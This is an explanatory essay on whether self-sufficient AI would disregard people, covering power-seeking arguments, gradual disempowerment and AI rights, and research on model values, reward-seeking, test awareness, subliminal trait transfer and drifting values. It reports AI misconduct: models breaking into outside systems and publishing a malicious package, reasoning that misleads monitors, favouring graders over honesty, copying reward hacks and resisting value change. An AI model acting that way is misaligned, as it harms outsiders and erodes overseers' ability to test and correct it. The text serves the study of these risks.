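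If counting states predicts real behaviour, engineers can make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in all 90 states, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. Either way, the theorem is a much weaker warning. The informal argument about the pi calculator still holds, because it depends on the content of a particular goal rather than on the number of states, and counting sheep produces no digits of pi.

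Thorstad's other main objection is that neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. A man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her would become a robber if those two values were swapped. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal of some kind. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out decent.

Training does go wrong in other ways. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from wider experience. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not and gave sensible moral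 reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognize a monstrous plan, and Bostrom's point was that an agent can recognize that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

Gallow grants the pessimists more than Thorstad does. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires really are random, and asks what it would probably choose. Given two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options or a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to pick options that give it more choices later. For instance, if it can take the first of five prizes now or wait and choose among the other four, there is only a one-in-five chance that it likes the first prize best, so it will probably wait.

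Gallow finds no general tendency for agents to stay alive or gather resources. An agent that favours having more choices may still risk its survival. For example, it might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, lets it face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so an agent with random desires can favour it. Even when an agent tends towards one act over another, it may still be very unlikely to do it. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

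Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea that artificial agents will seek power by default. If one position allows an agent to do everything that another allows and more, agents with random goals will tend to choose the first. Many positions can't be ranked this way. An agent that is content with almost any outcome mostly wants protection against a few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make a few wonderful outcomes more likely, so they could disagree about which of two positions gives them more useful power. But near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything, is attractive for nearly every goal.

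The prediction is therefore strongest for a system with a good chance of controlling nearly everything, and weak for one among many rivals. Self-sufficiency removes one obstacle to control, since the system no longer needs people, but other self-sufficient systems might still stop it. It is also possible to gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so obliging that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza without taking power from the others.

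### How much land people would get

An agent that seeks power may also care about people, and how much it leaves them depends on how it cares. Suppose it divides 100 units of land between its own project, which gets x, and people, who get y. It values the result at x + w·y, where w is the weight it gives to people's land. Moving one unit from its project to people changes that value by w − 1. If w is 0.99, each unit moved lowers the value by 0.01, so the agent gives people nothing, even though it cares about their land almost as much as its own.

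If the agent instead values the result at x + w·log y, where x is the project's land, y is people's land and log is the natural logarithm, an extra unit for the project is always worth 1, while an extra unit for people is worth w/y. The first units for people are therefore worth a great deal to the agent, and later ones less and less. The two values are equal when y = w, so people get w units.

For the agent in the last row of the table, extra land for its project also matters less the more it already has. This agent gives people a fixed share, w/(1 + w).

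| What the agent maximizes | People's land if w = 0.01 | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.99 | If w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + w·y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| x + w·log y | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 |
| log x + w·log y | 1 | 33 | 50 | 83 |

The shape of the agent's values matters as much as their strength. With a weight of 0.5, people get nothing, half a unit or a third of the land, depending on that shape. The difference grows if the agent expands. With 10,000 units to divide, the agent in the third row would still leave people w units, while the one in the last row would leave them a hundred times as much as before.

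Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI could seek power without wanting to destroy humanity, just as a state that seeks power doesn't destroy all its competitors. One reason they give is that a state may place some weight on the welfare of people in other countries. The table supports them only in part, because in the second row even a large weight can leave people with nothing. States may also hold back because their neighbours could fight, which people might not be able to do against an AI.

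A small allotment might not be enough to live on, either. If the 100 units were all the land on Earth, 0.01 of a unit would be about half the size of Belgium. An agent that values "people" might also do so in a way they would hate, such as keeping a few thousand of them comfortable in captivity. A firm rule against taking inhabited land would protect people better than a weight, as long as the agent couldn't reinterpret the rule or empty the land first.

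### People whom nobody needs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI system planning it. In outline, their argument is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and spending, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. If AI replaces that work, these institutions lose a built-in reason to keep people healthy, educated and content, and people lose much of their ability to steer.
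3. These institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
4. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, as when companies use the profits from automation to influence the law.
5. People could therefore lose their influence over the future for good, and in the end might not be able to get what they need to live.

Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Workers can also threaten to strike, but a strike achieves nothing if machines can do their jobs. In a 2020 research agenda on existential safety, Andrew Critch and David Krueger worried that replacing human labour would weaken people's bargaining power just when they might need it to demand safer AI.

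Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer, through investments or government payments, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Measured growth could be high even if most of the economy produced things that no person wanted. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, so food could become unaffordable even if the economy were very productive.

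When people lose leverage, one reason for treating them well disappears, but that doesn't create a reason to treat them badly. Many countries support retired people, who do no paid work, and Norway looks after its citizens even though it earns a great deal from oil. But pensioners can vote and have working relatives, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still needs workers. Full automation would end the need for workers everywhere at once, so these examples are encouraging but not very close comparisons.

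Competition could turn neglect into harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that keep people involved to lose out to those that don't. A company that pays human managers to check its AI's decisions will be slower than one that lets the AI decide. Governments could prevent this by imposing the same rule on every company, but they would also be competing with other governments, and their revenue might come mainly from taxing AI. The argument is much weaker if countries can agree on rules.

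### Trade with a far better worker

Economists usually cite comparative advantage in reply to the fear that better workers make others useless. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much of one good each gives up to produce another.

Suppose an AI can make 100 doses of medicine or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one dose or do four repairs. In ten hours, the person could make 10 doses, or do 40 repairs for the AI in exchange for 20 doses. The AI would spend 12 minutes making those doses and save the 24 minutes it would have spent on the repairs. The trade would leave the person with twice as much medicine and the AI with 12 extra minutes.

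The example leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the amount that supports the person for those ten hours could instead run the AI for an extra hour. Trading with the person gains the AI 12 minutes, but taking the land and energy would gain it 60. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade when both sides keep what they have, not that it is better than taking the other side's resources.

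An AI could leave a person without a living even if it never stole anything. Suppose the land and energy that support a person through ten hours of work could instead run an AI for one hour. If the AI can do 100 repairs in that hour, renting those resources would cost the value of 100 repairs, but the person can do only 40 in ten hours. A person who owned the land could live well on the rent, so property would protect people after their labour had stopped doing so. Horses owned no property. They could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

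In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with different goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI's owners can switch it off or retrain it at any time, so the AI has a reason to act against them first. Knowing this, the owners have a reason to switch it off even sooner. To prevent conflict, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then profit from many small deals, and both would lose that income if they fought.

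A hypothetical example shows when each side has reason to keep the peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 a year to each side. A side that attacks gets 5 in the first year but only 1 a year after that, because the conflict continues. Over three years, peace is worth 9 and attacking is worth 7, so a side that expects the relationship to last should keep the peace. But if the AI became self-sufficient and would win outright, it would get 5 in the first year and 4 a year after that. Attacking would then be worth 13 over three years, and it would be worth more than peace over any period.

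Legal rights would therefore help most while people and AI still need each other, or while neither could win a conflict without heavy losses. They might last longer if AI systems used the same courts to settle disputes among themselves, since an AI that helped to seize people's land might fear losing its own next. However, European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Rights for AI could also speed up the loss of human influence, because an AI that can own land can outbid people for it.

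### Would an AI build its own replacement?

Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the usual view that any AI able to improve itself will do so because more ability helps with almost any goal. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would face a problem that human engineers also face. The improved AI might have different goals, and it would then want to keep them and be too capable for the old AI to stop. Salib thinks this applies whether the AI trains a new model or edits itself. Salib also doubts that an AI could stop just before its goals changed, unless it had learned to read goals reliably from the numbers inside a model.

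If Salib is right, recursive self-improvement could slow down because the AI refuses to take part. The likelihood of refusal depends on what the AI stands to gain. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal without a successor, while a successor would achieve 100 if it shared the goal and nothing if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of a shared goal is above 10 percent. If the AI expects people to switch it off soon, leaving it time to achieve only 2 units, a chance above 2 percent is enough. An AI in a weak position might therefore build a successor that a more secure AI would consider too risky.

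Omohundro expected AI systems to think very carefully before changing themselves, for the reason Salib gives, but thought they would still do it and that trying to stop them was hopeless. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes a similar view and adds that an AI might not improve itself in ways people would like.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the premise that a rational agent must protect its goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. On this view, an AI could let its goals change without being irrational. Gallow's results give Salib some support, though. An agent choosing whether to change its desires judges the options by its present ones, and in many simple cases randomly chosen desires favour keeping desires unchanged.

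Many improvements are also unlikely to change an AI's goals. An AI can speed up the code it runs on or get more chips without becoming a different agent, and the software feedback loop depends partly on such gains. Salib's argument applies best to training a new model, where a change in goals would be hardest to rule out.

AI companies may not let an AI choose whether to help improve AI. A commenter on the forum post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively...* expects that once models are good enough to do this work, their makers will have them do it, and notes that this has already started. An AI could refuse or secretly do poor work, but the company could use a different model. Replacing models in this way would favour systems that don't mind what their successors want.

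Salib accepted on a Lawfare podcast that recursive self-improvement is somewhat less dangerous if AI can understand the risk before it can improve itself. Even then, an AI's reluctance to build a successor might not protect people. The same commenter expects AI to become able to take over the world before it can make a more powerful AI that shares its values. It could take over first and then take its time building a successor.

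### What the system would have to value

The third claim follows only if a self-sufficient system has goals that more land, energy or time could always serve better. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to conquer anything, because that would delay the milk. But an AI calculating the digits of pi could always use more resources, because the task never ends.

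The system would also need to have no concern for people that grows strong when they have little, and no rule against harming them that it treats as binding. It could still give people some weight, since a weight of 0.99 has the same result as zero in the second row of the land table. Its values could also change as it improved, as long as none of its successors acquired that kind of concern.

Finally, a self-sufficient system would displace people only if it expected to gain more than it would lose through resistance, broken agreements or the reaction of other AI systems. A single indifferent system might be unable to do much harm if stronger systems cared about people. But if indifferent systems grew faster because they devoted no resources to people, they might soon overtake the systems that cared.

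## What present AI systems show about goals and their inheritance

No self-sufficient AI system exists, so nobody can observe whether one would disregard people. But the third claim depends on what goals AI systems have, where those goals come from and whether improved versions keep them, all of which researchers can test, at least roughly, in present models.

### Whether models value some lives above others

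*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have consistent values by repeatedly asking 23 of them to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers also asked each question with the options swapped, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

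They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain the choices:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((utility of x − utility of y) / spread)

The function Φ comes from the bell curve, and the spread describes how inconsistent the model's choices are. When two outcomes have equal utilities, the model chooses each half the time. If x's utility is higher by one spread, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time.

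The scores fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model has no consistent ranking if it prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle like this. The largest models also tended to follow their rankings in open-ended answers. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

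The models ranked some outcomes in ways no developer would want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, although they were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

The ten-to-one figure needs care. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting this curve for each country:

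utility = a × log(number of lives) + b

Suppose that *a* is 0.2 for both countries, *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan, and the spread is 1. The model then chooses one Japanese life over one American life only 68 percent of the time, but the exchange rate is e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten American lives to one Japanese life. A mild preference can produce an extreme exchange rate if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

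Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about lives in the same 11 countries, but let it express a preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth point meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the rankings result largely from how researchers ask the question.

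The neutral answers don't settle whether GPT-4o has such a preference, because a model may deny one when asked outright, as Mazeika and colleagues had already noted. GPT-4o could have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. It could also really be indifferent, in which case a forced choice makes some trivial habit look like a value. The habit could still matter in practice. An AI system that controls the last free ambulance has to send it somewhere, so a slight preference would decide who gets it.

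In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preferences hold up in ordinary tasks. They had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate of ten to one in one kind of writing could be four to one or 25 to one in another.

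Preferences also don't seem to make models try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit them. They had the models write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could recognize extra effort, because when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, their texts won 77 percent of the time.

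When winning would fund something generally considered harmful, however, the models wrote worse texts than when there was no sponsor. Their training against causing harm seems to have affected their work more than their rankings of countries or animals did.

A preference can affect what a model chooses to do even if it doesn't affect how well the model writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. But the argument that AI will take people's resources is about an agent that pursues the same goal in every setting. The models in these experiments have fairly stable broad preferences, though their trade-offs change with the task and they show little sign of working harder for what they prefer.

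### Learning to please the grader

A model could also acquire a goal from the way companies train it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program called a grader scores the attempts. The developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards doing the task well, nobody can tell these two goals apart by watching the model.

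Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

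| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as between two equivalent ways to write a loop. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader over users and developers more often, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

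These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that people used. The experiment also can't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. Approval might be its final goal, or a way to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue something else later. Neither motive would give it a reason to treat people well once their judgement no longer affected it, which could be the case for a self-sufficient system.

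A goal like this can spread without anybody rewarding it directly. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 50 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 30 of those, but succeeds in only 20 of the other 50. If it is then trained to imitate its 50 successful attempts, it will think about the grader 60 percent of the time. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In the paper's simplest simulation, traits that tended to occur alongside rewarded behaviour became more common, even though the reward did not depend on them.

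More varied training may make the problem worse, according to a simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. Suppose an AI trains on 100 tasks, and each success makes the habit that produced it 10 percent stronger. If all the tasks are of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind gets 100 boosts, and so does the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If there are 20 kinds with five tasks each, each specialized trick gets only five boosts and becomes 1.6 times as strong. The general habit still gets 100 and becomes nearly 14,000 times as strong, so it can overtake the specialized tricks even if it was very rare at the start.

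But trying to do what the user wants is a general habit too, and it gets the same 100 boosts if the graders are right. Pleasing the grader has an advantage only when a grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If five of the 100 tasks have faulty graders, the habit of pleasing the grader ends up 1.6 times as strong as the habit of trying to do what the user wants. After 1,000 tasks with the same share of faults, it is about 117 times as strong. So the number of faulty graders may matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

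These numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows how strong the effect is in the training of leading models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

It is also hard to predict how far a bad habit will spread. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In the first, from 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous and immoral advice on unrelated subjects. In the second, from August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. It cheated often on graded tasks but otherwise behaved as well as the ordinary version, for instance by refusing to help with a terrorist plot. However, the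 researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A model can therefore behave well in most tests but very differently in a particular setting.

### Harming outsiders to finish a task

The closest real example of indifference comes from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected.

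In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by restarting the model partway through and changing the evidence. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

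Anthropic also showed the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the earlier work. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognize the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the original's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but that may have been luck, since it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

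These models harmed outsiders because the harm counted for too little against the task. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The task was an attack, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. The company searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. However, it was investigating its own models and used Claude to review the suspicious records. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

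In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced it.

### When models suspect a test

Improvements like this are hard to interpret because models often detect that they are being tested. OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about being tested, and that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, for example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

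Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 percent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 30 percent of the rest. If it classifies 95 percent of laboratory cases as likely tests, researchers will measure a rate of 3.4 percent. If it classifies only 10 percent of cases in ordinary use that way, the rate there will be about 27 percent.

The 30 percent could also be too high. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better in a real system. But Mythos 5 also wrote this when its surroundings were real, and its reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs.

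### Traits hidden in unrelated data

For self-improving AI, a model's own goals matter less than those of the models it helps to build. Companies increasingly train models on text written by other models. If a model with a bad trait writes some of that text, the obvious precaution is to remove every passage that shows the trait.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as passing on a trait through data that seems meaningless, such as lists of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the "teacher", that its favourite colour is emerald. The teacher then writes text that has nothing to do with colours, and the researchers train a second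 copy, the "student", on that text. When asked for its favourite colour, the student answers "emerald" more often than before.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same internal numbers. Liking emerald slightly changes how the teacher processes everything, including which digits it picks when it writes a list. A student that started with the same numbers can imitate those digits most easily by changing in the same direction, which makes it like emerald too. The same digits should not have this effect on a model that started with different internal numbers.

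That explanation now looks incomplete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that an animal preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs whose models differed in size and so couldn't have started with the same parameters. Amjith and colleagues found that a preference learned from lists of numbers can carry over to pictures. When they used a student model to interpret the prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often.

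Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the numbers instead, and it could also disappear when they changed the student's standing instructions. If this holds generally, a company could avoid much of the problem by choosing a different training method.

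Most of these experiments involve simple preferences for an animal or a colour. They show that filtering the text isn't a complete safeguard, but they don't show that a complicated trait, such as how much weight a model gives to human welfare, would pass intact from one generation to the next.

### Cheating learned from other agents

Agents can also pick up habits without any training by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

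When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but agents could still learn a working method from the record, and 34 percent of those who saw a cheat there copied it.

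Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

A company that uses teams of agents for AI research could have this problem if its automatic checks contain mistakes. One accepted shortcut could turn up in hundreds of experiments, and the company might then use that work to train its next model. However, the habit didn't last well on its own. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated 70 percent of the time after moving to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, only slightly above that of agents that hadn't seen a cheat.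 On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Honest agents could also limit the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the ranking of companies may depend on the test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

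### Small losses over many generations

A self-improving AI system might go through many generations, and small losses of a trait in each one can add up. Suppose a company wants its models to put people's safety before finishing a task, and each generation keeps 98 percent of this trait from the one before. About 82 percent is left after ten generations, and about 36 percent after 50.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured how much of a trait survived as it passed down a chain of ten models through unrelated lists of numbers. The first model showed the trait in every answer, the next in 56 percent and the tenth in 21 percent. After the first drop, each generation kept about 90 percent of what the previous one had. These results are a poor guide to how quickly intended values would fade, because companies train those values directly instead of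 relying on unrelated data to pass them on.

Companies can also test each generation and correct it before building the next. The table shows how much of the trait remains if every generation loses 2 percent of what it inherits and the developers then close part of the gap between the result and the original standard.

| Generation | No correction | A tenth of the shortfall repaired | Half of the shortfall repaired |
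|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 85% | 98% |

Even weak correction eventually stops the decline, because the further a model has drifted, the more there is to repair. But developers have to compare every generation with the original standard. If they compare each model only with its predecessor, every one will look 98 percent faithful, and they will miss the cumulative loss.

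Correction also depends on finding the fault. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, a tenth-generation model showed no sign of the trait once the researchers removed its standing instructions. But the trait reappeared when they applied the internal change from this model's training to the original, untrained model. A test of behaviour alone could have missed it. Amjith and colleagues used a method that examines a model's internal numbers instead, and identified the hidden preference in nearly every student model they tried. A subtle change in how a model treats people would be much harder to find this way.

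Real drift may not be a steady 2 percent either. Reinforcement learning can push every generation in the same direction, for instance towards pleasing graders, and the push may get stronger as companies use more of it. As AI takes over more of AI development, it will probably also do more of the testing. If the models that write and grade the tests have drifted too, their corrections could move each new generation towards their own values instead of the ones people intended.
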